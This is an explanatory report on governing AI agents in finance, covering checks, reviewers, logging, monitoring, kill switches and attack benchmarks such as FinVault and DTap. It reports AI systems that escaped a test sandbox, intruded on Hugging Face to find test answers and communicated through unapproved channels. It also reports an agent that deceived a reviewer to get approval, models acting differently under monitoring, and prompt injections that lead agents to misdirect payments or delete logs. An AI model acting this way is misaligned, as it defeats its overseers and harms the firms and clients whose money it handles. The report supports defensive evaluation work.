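An AI checker may still catch things that a fixed rule would miss. Suppose an emailed invoice says that payment must go out today and asks the recipient not to phone because the office is closed. A person would find that suspicious, and a model might too, but a rule about amounts and accounts would ignore it. Some researchers are examining the agent itself instead of its requests. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a research system that "reads the mind" of agents and flags those about to do something risky.

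A bank can use both methods if the AI checker can only make an outcome stricter. The checker could turn an auto-execute into an escalation, but it could not release a payment that a fixed rule had stopped. An attacker who fooled the checker would still face every fixed rule. The drawback is that the checker would add false alarms. If the agent made 1,000 legitimate payments a day and the checker wrongly flagged 2% of them, staff would have 20 extra reviews a day.

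### How bad actions get past the check

A rule can miss cases its writer did not think of. If the insurer's limit says "250,000" without naming a currency, a payment of £240,000 passes, although it is worth more than $250,000. Uchibeke's sample policy for refunds avoids this by refusing any request that lacks an amount or a currency. Refusing every action that no rule permits also helps, because it blocks actions nobody considered, but it does not stop an action that a badly written rule permits.

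**False information in the envelope.** The agent writes its own envelope, so an attacker who controls the agent can influence the envelope's contents. According to Boksic, SAFR acknowledges that a sophisticated prompt injection could produce a false but internally consistent action trace. For example, the treasury agent might state that the supplier had confirmed its new account by telephone when nobody had called. Boksic suggests comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's requests, which would reveal some claimed steps that never happened.

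A firm should also avoid basing a decision on information that comes only from the agent. The insurer's checkpoint needs to read the date of the account change from the supplier register, because the agent could get around the 30-day rule by putting an older date in the envelope. A gateway helps here because it checks the actual request, but it may not have the agent's reasons. An envelope includes the reasons but relies on the agent to state them honestly, so a firm has grounds to use both.

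**Harmful sequences.** Uchibeke's software evaluates each tool call separately, and the paper acknowledges that several permitted calls could add up to a forbidden result, such as small transfers that together exceed a limit. A draft of the next version adds running totals, which would catch these transfers. The rolling caps on payments would also catch them.

Checking totals does not catch a fraud that depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the treasury agent is allowed to update suppliers' contact details and to write to suppliers to confirm bank accounts. A fraudster gets it to change a supplier's contact address to one he controls. The agent then writes to that address to ask whether the supplier's new bank account is correct, and the fraudster replies that it is. Each step looks like good practice, and a reviewer who sees only the last one may be reassured by the confirmation. The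 insurer could forbid confirming an account through contact details that changed in the past 30 days, but someone has to think of that rule first, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with each tool the agent can use.

Fixed rules add little delay. Uchibeke measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, excluding network time. At that rate, an agent that made forty tool calls to settle an invoice would take about two seconds longer. That is trivial for an invoice, but it could be too slow for an agent that trades in fast markets. Human review takes minutes or hours, and a payment may miss the day's cut-off while it waits.

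When the authorisation service is unavailable, Uchibeke's design refuses every action, so an attacker can't get payments through by disabling the check. However, an outage at 15:00 could also delay the next day's salaries. Most firms should choose this setting for payments, and any firm that does needs staff who can make urgent payments without the agent.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

Escalation moves the decision to a person, who may stop checking closely. IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) calls this automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests.

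Reviewers can fall into the habit of approving payments without reading them, because bad payments are rare and reviews take time. Suppose an agent escalates 200 payments a day and one in 1,000 is bad. The reviewer will see a bad payment about once every five days, and at two minutes each, the reviews will take almost seven hours a day. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time and would save most of those hours.

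Sending more payments to review can therefore mean staff catch fewer bad ones. Suppose the 200 escalations include every bad payment, but the tired reviewer catches only 40% of them. The firm then improves its rules and escalates 50 payments a day, which include 90% of the bad ones. With four times as long for each payment, the reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones escalated, or 72% of all bad payments. These figures are invented, and a firm would have to measure its own, but the example is a reason to choose escalation triggers carefully, as the FSB advises, instead of adding one after every incident.

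An agent may also try to persuade the reviewer. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 safety-test runs disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to get a human reviewer to approve it. The actions caused no real harm. Relying on the contract and the payment history gave the insurer's reviewer some protection against such persuasion.

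A firm can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting bad requests among the real ones and automatically blocking payment if a reviewer approves a planted request. If a reviewer catches 9 of 20 planted requests in a month, d in the earlier formula is about 0.45, not 0.8. Planted requests should resemble real fraud and vary from month to month, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests. A low score may result from a confusing screen or an impossible workload as much as from carelessness, so the firm should check the screen and the workload before blaming the reviewer.

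## Monitoring agents, keeping records and stopping them

Some bad actions will get past both the runtime checks and the reviewers. When one does, the bank has to notice it, stop the agent and work out what happened, which is possible only if it was already keeping records.

### Reconstructing a payment

Suppose the invoice agent paid a supplier $4,200 twice for the same delivery. The payment system shows two payments and the agent's name, which is enough to ask for the money back. It does not show whether the cause was a forged invoice, a bad rule or a faulty tool, so the same thing could happen tomorrow. An investigator needs a fuller record of the second payment (the details here are invented):

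| Entry | Second payment | What it tells the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Pay approved invoices due this week, from the head of accounts | The agent had authority to pay |
| Data read | Scanned invoice 7731-A, and the supplier's record as it stood that day | The emailed copy had a different reference, 7731 |
| Tool calls | Search for earlier payments of 7731-A, then a payment request | The agent looked for a duplicate and found none |
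| Rule applied | Below $5,000, and enough left on the purchase order | The order covered three deliveries, so the limit did not help |
| Approval | None required | No reviewer saw the payment |
| Result | Paid at 10:42 | The money has left the bank |
| Versions | Model, instructions and tools, including a search tool updated two days earlier | The update may have caused the error |

The recorded versions show why the search missed the first payment. The old search tool ignored letters at the end of a reference and would have found the payment, but the new tool does not ignore them. Without the version record, the bank might have blamed the model.

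The bank has to store a copy of what the agent read, because a log entry such as "opened supplier 118" is of little use if someone has since edited that supplier's details.

In *MI9*, a design for supervising agents while they run, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) recommend recording events inside the agent as well. Several of them worked in model risk management at Barclays, though the paper does not represent the bank's views. Their log covers the agent's planning (setting a goal, reading its memory), its actions, and its interactions with people and other agents. Some software for building agents exposes all of these events, but some exposes mainly the actions. A bank buying an agent should ask which events it can record.

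Log entries are often scattered across systems. One payment may leave traces on a mail server, in a purchasing database, in the payment system and at the company that hosts the model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists such fragmented logging among the obstacles to monitoring. The report, which NIST published in March, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It is not specific to finance and sets no requirements. A bank can make the traces easier to join by giving each task a number and attaching it to every call made for that task.

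A full log also holds a lot of personal data, which makes it a target for thieves and limits whom the bank may share it with. The bank can keep the documents in a separate store that fewer people can open and include only references to them in the log. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advises firms to keep audit logs "where appropriate". A log seems appropriate for any agent that moves money.

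### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence of an attack, as in the EFR's example of an invoice with hidden instructions to delete the audit logs. A harmless-looking request may be enough to make an agent do this. Autokaam's *Five Eyes spook shops warn agentic AI too wonky* describes a scenario, from guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, in which someone asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent, which has write access, does both.

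The systems that receive the agent's requests should therefore write the entries, and the agent's credentials should not open the place where the bank stores them. The bank can also make later changes visible by linking the entries with hashes. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different string. Each entry's hash covers the previous hash as well:

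hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the text of entry n and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 41, its stored hash no longer matches. If they replace that hash too, entry 42's hash no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Someone with full control of the storage could recalculate the whole chain or delete the latest entries, so the bank should copy the newest hash to a separate system every few minutes.

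### Why a model's explanation is not a record

If a manager asks the agent why it paid twice, the model composes an answer from whatever text it has at that moment. The answer would probably be fluent, but it could be false. For example, the model might say that it compared the two invoices and took them for separate deliveries, when the log shows that the agent never opened the first invoice during the second task.

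Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, which is more useful because it comes before the action. Software can scan this reasoning for signs of trouble, and an investigator can use it to decide where to look. It is not proof, because a model can leave out something that influenced it, and Rao and colleagues cite research warning that a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring. Each claim in the reasoning needs to be checked against the tool calls.

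The log can prove which account number the agent read on an invoice, but not that the account belonged to the supplier.

### Unusual behaviour and suspicious sequences

Live monitoring means checking the same entries while the agent is still working. It should cover more than attacks. Rao and colleagues also include whether the system still works as intended and complies with the rules, whether the service stays available, how people use it, and its effects on society. A bank that watched only for intruders would miss an agent that had become less accurate since its last update.

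To recognise unusual behaviour, the bank needs a baseline, a description of what the agent normally does. Wang and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each goal, because an agent that is closing the month's accounts will use different tools from one that is paying suppliers. They then measure how far current behaviour has moved from the baseline. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

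JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the normal share of calls to tool i, qᵢ is the current share and mᵢ is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they have no tool in common. Suppose 40% of the invoice agent's calls normally read invoices, 40% search purchase orders and 20% request payments. Today the share that search purchase orders has fallen to 20%, and the other 20% search the staff directory, which the agent has never used before. The divergence is about 0.12. Whether that should trigger an alarm depends on how much the mix varies on ordinary days. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners still lack agreed ways to set baselines and thresholds.

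A baseline also goes out of date. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, advises firms to reassess their controls after changes to an agent's model, tools, prompts or mandate. The bank then has to relearn what is normal for the agent. Wang and colleagues suggest starting from the baseline of a similar agent, or setting cautious thresholds until the bank has enough data.

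Updating the baseline continuously can hide gradual change, because an agent that gained access to one more system each week would never look very different from the week before. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, told NIST that firms should treat a gradual build-up of credentials and stored knowledge as a warning sign even if no single action has set off an alert. A bank can catch such a build-up by also comparing the agent with the version it originally approved.

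Other problems can be detected only from the order of events. Wang and colleagues write rules that track a sequence of states. In their example, a bank transfer puts the agent into a "pending approval" state, and the rule raises an alarm unless a manager approves within 60 seconds. The same method could catch the fraud in which an agent changes a supplier's contact address and then uses the new address to confirm a bank account. Each step is permitted, but the rule would keep track of the first and check the second against it.

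Such rules depend on event records arriving promptly. The paper claims that late records can cause missed violations but never false alarms. That seems too strong for the transfer rule, because if the record of a manager's approval arrived late, the software would wrongly flag the transfer as unapproved. A 60-second deadline would also push managers to approve transfers without reading the requests. If the software only monitors transfers, the money may already be gone when it raises an alarm, so the payment system has to hold each transfer until the approval arrives.

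### How rare events flood reviewers

Suppose a bank's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 9 genuine alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take staff about 50 hours a day.

If q is the share of calls that are harmful, t the share of harmful calls the monitor catches and f the share of harmless calls it flags, then:

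share of alarms that are genuine = tq ÷ (tq + f(1 − q))

With t = 0.9, q = 0.0001 and f = 0.01, only 0.9% of alarms are for harmful calls. Even if the monitor caught every harmful call, the share would rise only to 1%, because harmless calls are so numerous that they produce nearly all the alarms. The bank can raise the threshold for an alarm, but the monitor will then miss more harmful calls. If a stricter setting cut false alarms to 10 a day but caught only 6 of the 10 harmful calls, staff would have a manageable list to check but would miss the other four.

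Combining signals can give a better trade-off between false alarms and missed harmful calls. Suppose the bank raises an alarm only when two monitors of this quality both flag a call. If their mistakes are independent, they will wrongly flag about 10 harmless calls a day and catch about 8 of the harmful ones, so 45% of alarms are genuine. Real monitors are rarely independent, however; a busy month-end, for example, might set off both at once.

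In the MI9 paper, Wang and colleagues tested their design on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and reported that it detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% for the better of two combinations of existing monitoring tools. They reported a "false positive rate" of 0.0121%, but they calculated it by dividing false alarms by all alarms, whereas f divides them by all harmless calls. By their definition, the monitor in the example above has a false positive rate of 99%. The scenarios also contained many violations, so the low figure does not show how many alarms a bank would get on an ordinary day.

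Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results, and the paper calls for trials on live systems. It also reports that the design detected nearly all violations but blocked only 58% of attempts as they happened, which makes the detection much less useful.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested monitoring and response at two AI companies. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models in an environment without direct internet access, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a way out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test.

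Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion by connecting several signals that an AI model had first separated from the daily noise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, and the company found no sign of tampering with public models. Staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events and rebuilt the timeline in hours rather than the usual days. The first commercial models they tried refused to process the attack data because the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so staff switched to an open model on the company's own computers. Banks would benefit from checking before an incident whether their own analysis tools would also refuse attack data.

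The intruder had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI was slower to understand what was happening. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that one of the company's teams saw early signs in late May, including forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant those signs were. Staff fixed the faults they had found and restarted the tests, but the models regained internet access. An alert on 19 July, about a week after the models had entered Hugging Face's systems, led OpenAI to the cause.

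OpenAI already had monitors that scan models' reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the intrusion. This estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

The company is now setting clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A bank might need to move faster, because the invoice agent, working at its maximum rate, would reach its $50,000 daily cap in that time.

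The models were unusually capable and were being tested with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a bank's invoice agent would break out of its limits. But CNA lists it among the events that raised policymakers' concern in the months before the FSB strengthened its advice on agents.

Banks can still learn from the incident. They can limit how long an agent may run, keep credentials and logs out of its reach, separate test environments from live systems and check that their kill switches work.

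Shorter runs give an agent less time to stray from its task, and its access expires sooner. They also conflict with plans for longer runs. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that by June, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, had described plans for agents in 2026 that could work alone for hours, and had said that security concerns meant longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use. A bank that splits a long task into short runs has to monitor the notes passed from one run to the next, because an instruction planted in them could survive every restart.

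### Shutting an agent down

Suppose a bank has an agent that approves and pays out personal loans of up to $10,000. At 14:10, staff learn that it has been accepting altered payslips, and they use the kill switch.

The switch first stops the agent's process. It must also turn off automatic restarts, because many computing platforms restart a program that ends unexpectedly. Staff keep a copy of the agent's memory and settings for the investigation. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

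Next, the bank withdraws the agent's access. A revoked token may keep working for a few minutes, so the payment system and the customer database also need to refuse any request carrying the agent's identifier. The bank should replace any other credentials the agent could have seen. Hugging Face replaced the credentials the intruder had reached and began replacing others as a precaution.

The agent may have started other agents, so the bank looks up which sub-agents it created, perhaps a dozen that collect documents from applicants, and stops them too. Under MI9, a restriction on the parent agent can pass down to its sub-agents automatically. But a list of sub-agents includes only those started through the official route. In the July incident, models on separate tests communicated through channels that nobody had approved. Staff should therefore also search for scheduled jobs, saved notes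 and messages to other agents.

That leaves the unfinished loans. Suppose there are 30:

- 18 have no decision yet, and staff take them over.
- 7 have approval but no payment, and the bank holds them until someone has checked the payslips.
- 3 have been paid but do not appear in the loan ledger, so staff add them.
- 2 are uncertain, because the agent sent a payment request and stopped before the reply arrived.

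For the last two, staff have to check the payment system to find out what happened to each request. If they just sent the requests again, a customer might receive the loan twice.

Meanwhile, the bank needs a fallback process for new applications. If the agent handled 1,200 applications a day and ten staff can each handle 20, the backlog grows by 1,000 a day. The bank could return to its old scoring software for simple cases, or tell applicants to expect a delay. A second agent on the same model would be a poor substitute, because it might accept the same altered payslips.

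Fraud checks cannot wait in the same way. If the agent that screens outgoing payments stops, the bank can block every payment, let every payment through or fall back on simple rules. Under those rules, it might hold payments above $1,000 to new recipients and release the rest. Some fraud would get through, but most customers could still pay their bills.

These steps are unlikely to go smoothly the first time. Stephen T quoted the FSB's warning that overriding an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible" and asked the FSB to call for tested deactivation. In a drill, the bank would measure the time between the order to stop and the last action that any system accepted from the agent. That time counts towards T in the maximum-loss formula.

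### The cost of stopping

Stopping an agent abruptly can cause losses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent stopped partway through a set of trades, which leaves the firm exposed to price movements it meant to hedge. They propose four levels of response before a full stop. The firm can watch the agent more closely and require approval for risky decisions, let it finish its current task but start no new plans, remove some of its tools, or move it to an isolated environment where its tools return simulated results. Under their proposal, the firm uses emergency termination only for critical violations that these measures fail to contain.

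This suits an agent that is drifting or making mistakes. It is riskier when an attacker is in control, because every intermediate level gives the attacker more time. The isolated environment must also contain the agent, which the one in OpenAI's tests failed to do.

The decision depends partly on how reliable the alarm is. Let p be the probability that the alarm is genuine, H the harm per hour if the agent keeps running and C the cost per hour of stopping it. On average, stopping is worthwhile when:

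p × H > C

Suppose a faulty fraud-check agent would let through $500,000 of theft an hour, and stopping it would cost $40,000 an hour in delays and extra staff. An alarm from the single monitor described earlier has a 0.9% chance of being genuine, so the expected harm is $4,500 an hour. That is less than the cost of stopping the agent, so the bank should leave it running while investigating and perhaps holding the largest payments. When two monitors both raise an alarm, the chance is 45% and the expected harm is $225,000 an hour, so the bank should stop the agent.

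A good fallback process makes the kill switch easier to use because it lowers C. If stopping the agent would close the lending business for a week, staff will hesitate and look for reasons to think the alarm is false. Staff also need to practise the fallback, because people who have not assessed a loan by hand for two years will be slow and make mistakes. The bank might have them process a small share of applications manually every week. The fallback would also help if a supplier's model failed, a risk that the FSB covers under business continuity.

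A bank does not run a customer's agent, so it cannot stop the agent and can only refuse it access. TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* reports that banks are preparing to shut down affected accounts quickly and restore them afterwards. This protects the money but also locks out the customer, who may have rent to pay. Hong Kong's discussion paper calls for effective means of intervention, and the dedicated channel for agents proposed in Singapore would let a bank block an agent without locking out the customer.

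## Attack tests for financial agents

Before a bank gives an agent access to live accounts, its staff can test the agent by attacking it in a sandbox, an environment separate from live systems. Researchers published two large sets of these tests for finance in 2026, FinVault in January and the finance part of the DecodingTrust-Agent Platform in May. In both, most agents failed a sizeable share of the tests, although a few resisted more than 90% of the attacks.

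### How a test works

To test the invoice agent, the bank first builds a copy of the systems the agent uses (an inbox, a supplier register, purchase orders and a payment system) and fills it with invented data. The copy has to change when the agent acts. If the agent pays $4,200, the account balance should fall and the next search should show the payment. Many earlier tests gave agents tools that returned prewritten answers, so testers could only infer from the agent's text whether an attack had worked.

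The testers then give the agent normal tasks, such as paying the invoices due this week, and attack it. Every attack needs a goal that software can verify, such as moving $9,000 to a specific account. The attacker may be the user who talks to the agent, or an outsider who plants text in an email, a web page or a tool's description while an honest user asks for something ordinary.

After each run, a program inspects the final state of the system, and the testers then reset the copy. The program checks for the $9,000 payment and not what the agent wrote, because an agent can say it refused after sending the money, or claim to have made a payment that failed. The attacker can also plant text instructing the agent to leave the payment out of its reply. However, the program detects only the harm its author anticipated. If the agent changed a supplier's account number instead of paying the attacker,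 a program that checked only payments would record the attack as failed.

### Three measures of an agent

A useful test reports three rates:

- **Attack success rate:** successful attacks ÷ attacks attempted.
- **Success on normal tasks:** normal tasks completed correctly ÷ normal tasks attempted.
- **Wrongful refusal rate:** legitimate requests refused or blocked ÷ legitimate requests made.

An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%, so the bank also needs to know how many normal tasks the agent completes. The completion rate does not distinguish refusals from mistakes. Suppose two agents each complete 90 of 100 payments. The first refuses the remaining ten and passes them to staff, while the second sends them to the wrong suppliers. The bank can tell these problems apart by measuring the wrongful refusal rate, which is 10% for the first agent and 0% for the second.

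None of these rates measures how much harm an attack does. If five out of 100 attacks succeed against each of two banks' agents, one bank might lose $200 in small refunds and the other $250,000 in supplier payments. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) criticises yes-or-no success rates for this reason and proposes scores that take severity into account.

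### FinVault

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 31 scenarios based on real regulatory cases in credit, insurance, securities, payments, risk management and compliance. In one, the agent reviews transfers abroad and can search sanctions lists, compare trade documents, and send or reject the money. Each scenario includes several rules that an attacker could get the agent to break. In this one, an attacker could have the agent split a $50,000 transfer into ten of $5,000 to avoid an automatic report to the authorities.

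FinVault covers 107 weaknesses, of which 37 involve breaches of regulation or company policy, 30 fraudulent approvals, 19 ways around access controls, 13 information leaks and 8 ways to hide from auditors. The researchers tested each weakness with eight attack techniques, which makes 856 attacks. Finance and security specialists wrote the first versions, language models produced variations, and security experts checked them. All the attacks arrive in messages from the user, so FinVault is a better guide to customer-facing agents than to agents that read suppliers' invoices.

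The researchers ran the attacks on ten models without extra safeguards. The last column counts a weakness if at least one of the eight techniques exploited it.

| Model | Attack success rate | Weaknesses exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
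| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The last column matters more to a bank whose attackers can keep trying. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest attack success rate, but attackers exploited 28 of its weaknesses, compared with 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each of the eight techniques had an independent 6.7% chance against Haiku, at least one would have worked on 1 − 0.933⁸, or 43%, of the weaknesses. The actual figure was 26%, so the successes were concentrated on certain weaknesses. A bank that saw the same pattern could remove much of its risk by fixing a few rules or tools.

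Yang and colleagues suggest that the Claude models did well because they separate the operator's instructions from the user's messages more strictly and tend to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. But an agent that asked for clarification on every ordinary insurance claim would also have a low attack success rate. The researchers used the test's 107 legitimate requests to measure false alarms by separate safety filters, but did not report how often the agents themselves refused legitimate requests or failed to complete them.

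The next table compares the techniques. The averages are simple means of the published figures for the ten models.

| Technique | What the attacker does | Average | Qwen3-Max | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role playing | Gives the agent a character with different duties | 33.2% | 64.5% | 5.6% |
| Instruction overriding | Imitates a message from the system | 31.2% | 64.5% | 3.7% |
| Hypothetical scenario | Presents the request as an example or a study | 30.9% | 56.1% | 7.5% |
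| Emotional manipulation | Applies urgency or moral pressure | 27.6% | 53.3% | 9.3% |
| Authority impersonation | Poses as a regulator, executive or auditor | 25.0% | 43.9% | 4.7% |
| Direct data injection | Inserts forged values for a tool call | 23.4% | 38.3% | 7.5% |
| Progressive prompting | Starts with harmless requests and escalates | 22.9% | 38.3% | 6.5% |
| Encoding | Disguises the request in a character code | 21.5% | 41.1% | 8.4% |

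Attack success depended much more on the model than on the technique. Average success ranged from 22% to 33% across techniques, but from 7% to 50% across models. The two techniques the researchers class as adapted to finance, emotional manipulation and authority impersonation, averaged 26%. The prompt injection techniques averaged 27%, as did the jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that attacks adapted to finance consistently work better than technical ones.

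The paper's comparison of business areas is also doubtful. It reports that insurance was the most vulnerable area for most models and attributes this to the discretion involved in handling claims, but insurance had the highest rate for only three of the ten models. The paper's list of scenarios also puts supply-chain credit, wealth products, debt collection and trusts under insurance, and puts the review of insurance claims under credit. The published percentages match the numbers of attacks in that list, so the "insurance" result appears to describe other kinds of work.

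The safety filters, which are separate models that read the conversation and flag suspected attacks, performed poorly. LLaMA Guard 4 caught 61% of attacks but flagged 30% of legitimate requests. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged only 12% of legitimate requests but caught just 22% of attacks. LLaMA Guard 3 flagged a larger share of legitimate requests (44%) than of attacks (37%).

Yang and colleagues call LLaMA Guard 4 the most practical of the three filters, but where attacks are rare, nearly all its alarms would be false. They did not measure how far a filter would reduce the success rate of attacks on an agent, which depends on whether the filter catches attacks that fool the agent or those the agent would have refused anyway.

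### The DecodingTrust-Agent Platform

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, simulated more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack, PayPal and the broker Robinhood. The finance part has 600 tasks, split evenly between three situations:

- **Normal work:** 15 kinds of brokerage task, such as placing orders, reviewing portfolios and writing to clients.
- **A malicious user:** someone who wants the agent to commit one of 20 kinds of misconduct, including market manipulation and theft from elderly clients.
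- **Malicious surroundings:** an honest user whose agent encounters planted text on web pages, in news articles or in tool descriptions. The text pushes the agent towards one of 13 harms, such as buying the wrong share.

Another AI agent wrote the attacks. It had up to ten tries at each goal against an agent running GPT-5.1, and it used feedback from each failure to improve the next attempt. The researchers selected attacks that had worked and replayed them unchanged against other agents. The results therefore measure the share of these attacks that also worked on the other agents.

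The table gives the finance results by model and framework, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools.

| Framework | Model | Normal tasks completed | Attack success, malicious user | Attack success, malicious surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 96.6% | 30.5% | 35.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 97.7% | 51.5% | 40.4% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 12.8% | 37.8% | 33.6% |
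| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.9% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 95.1% | 22.0% | 60.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 96.5% | 11.0% | 15.5% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 18.5% | 34.9% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.4% | 68.0% | 54.8% |

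Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 completed almost the same share of normal tasks, yet malicious users succeeded about 13 times as often against GPT-5.2 when each model ran in its developer's own framework. Better security therefore did not require a less capable agent. GPT-OSS-120B failed most of its normal tasks but still carried out more than a third of the attacks. A weak agent can still do harm because placing one harmful order takes fewer steps than reviewing a portfolio.

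For some models, the choice of framework affected how often malicious users succeeded. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw halved their success rate, while Claude Opus 4.6 resisted them equally well in both. A bank therefore has to test the whole agent it intends to run, and test it again if it changes the framework.

When Chen and colleagues asked for the misconduct openly, eight of the nine combinations they tried refused every time, and Gemini 3 Pro complied in 2.5% of cases. Disguised attacks succeeded much more often when each step looked like ordinary business. GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's framework carried out all ten attacks that asked for churning (trading a client's account needlessly to earn commission), where each trade was a valid order. No agent carried out a scam that required it to pose as a government official and demand a client's assets, because the message itself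 was plainly fraudulent.

Attacks through the agent's environment worked in a similar way. Across the nine combinations, attacks that inflated the quantity of an order succeeded 41% of the time, and those that switched a purchase to a sale, or a sale to a purchase, succeeded 39% of the time. Attempts to sell everything and transfer the money out succeeded only 3% of the time. When a user has told the agent to buy 25 shares, it is already about to place an order, so the attacker has to change only one number. The researchers recommend comparing every value in a tool call with the user's original instruction. A runtime check could do this for shares and quantities.

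In one case, a user asked for 200 shares at $167.60 each, but false notices in three places led GPT-5.4 to buy 200 shares of another company at $6.33. Chen and colleagues describe this as a loss of $32,254, which is the difference in value between the two orders. The trade was a serious failure, but the client had spent only $1,266 on the wrong shares and still had the rest of the cash.

Tool descriptions were the most effective place to plant instructions. Against GPT models in OpenAI's framework, attacks through tool descriptions alone succeeded 47% to 55% of the time, compared with 1% to 4% for attacks through web pages and other data alone. Models appear to treat a tool's description as official documentation, though Claude Opus 4.6 never followed instructions planted there. The GPT results support the cyber agencies' advice to keep a list of approved tools and versions.

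The headline rates understate the harm because the researchers count an attack as successful only if it achieves its whole goal. By that count, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's framework resisted 139 of the 200 malicious users. But in 38% of those 139 cases, about 53, it placed trades, sent emails or took other harmful steps before it stopped. Adding the 61 complete successes gives about 114 attacks, or 57%, that did some harm. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 gives about 9%. A bank's own test should record each harmful action, because a later refusal does not reverse trades already placed.

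### CNFinBench and longer conversations

*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Ding et al., 2025) introduced CNFinBench, which tests financial knowledge, planning and resistance to attack through 29 kinds of task. The researchers ran 22 models on nearly 12,000 single questions and 321 hostile four-turn conversations. They graded answers by matching them to a key or having other language models judge them. On a sample, those judges agreed reasonably well with human experts. CNFinBench does not check the final state of a system, so it measures what a model writes more than what an agent would do.

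Its most useful finding is that persistent attackers can get past a model that resists single hostile requests. GPT-5 scored 98.8 and 99.9 out of 100 for safety on two sets of such requests, but 15.0 on conversations in which attackers posed as colleagues or engineers and built up to the harmful request. Across all models, violations in these conversations rose by 354% between the first turn and the second. A bank that tests its agent with one message at a time could miss this weakness.

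ICE-INTERN-full-7B, a small model adapted for finance, had the best score on those conversations, 82.9, which Ding and colleagues describe as notable resilience. But it scored 0.0 for database operations and 0.5 for calls to other software, so it may have looked safe because it could do so little.

### One score for everything

*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single score out of 100. All four authors work at China Mobile. The paper is an internet draft, a proposal to the body that develops internet standards, and expires in January 2027 unless it is replaced. It covers agents in general and imposes no duties on banks.

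The draft has 55 measures in four dimensions. Ten concern the model itself, 14 its interactions with users and outside material, nine its operation over time, and 22 basic matters such as credentials, privacy and suppliers. Each measure is the percentage of test cases the agent passes. The evaluator averages the measures in each dimension, with weights if needed, and then combines the four results:

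score = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + w₃D₃ + w₄D₄

Each D is a dimension's score and each w is its weight. The weights must add up to 100%. A score of 80 or more means low risk, 60 to 80 medium risk, and below 60 high risk. The draft also requires a low-risk agent to have no medium-risk or high-risk defects.

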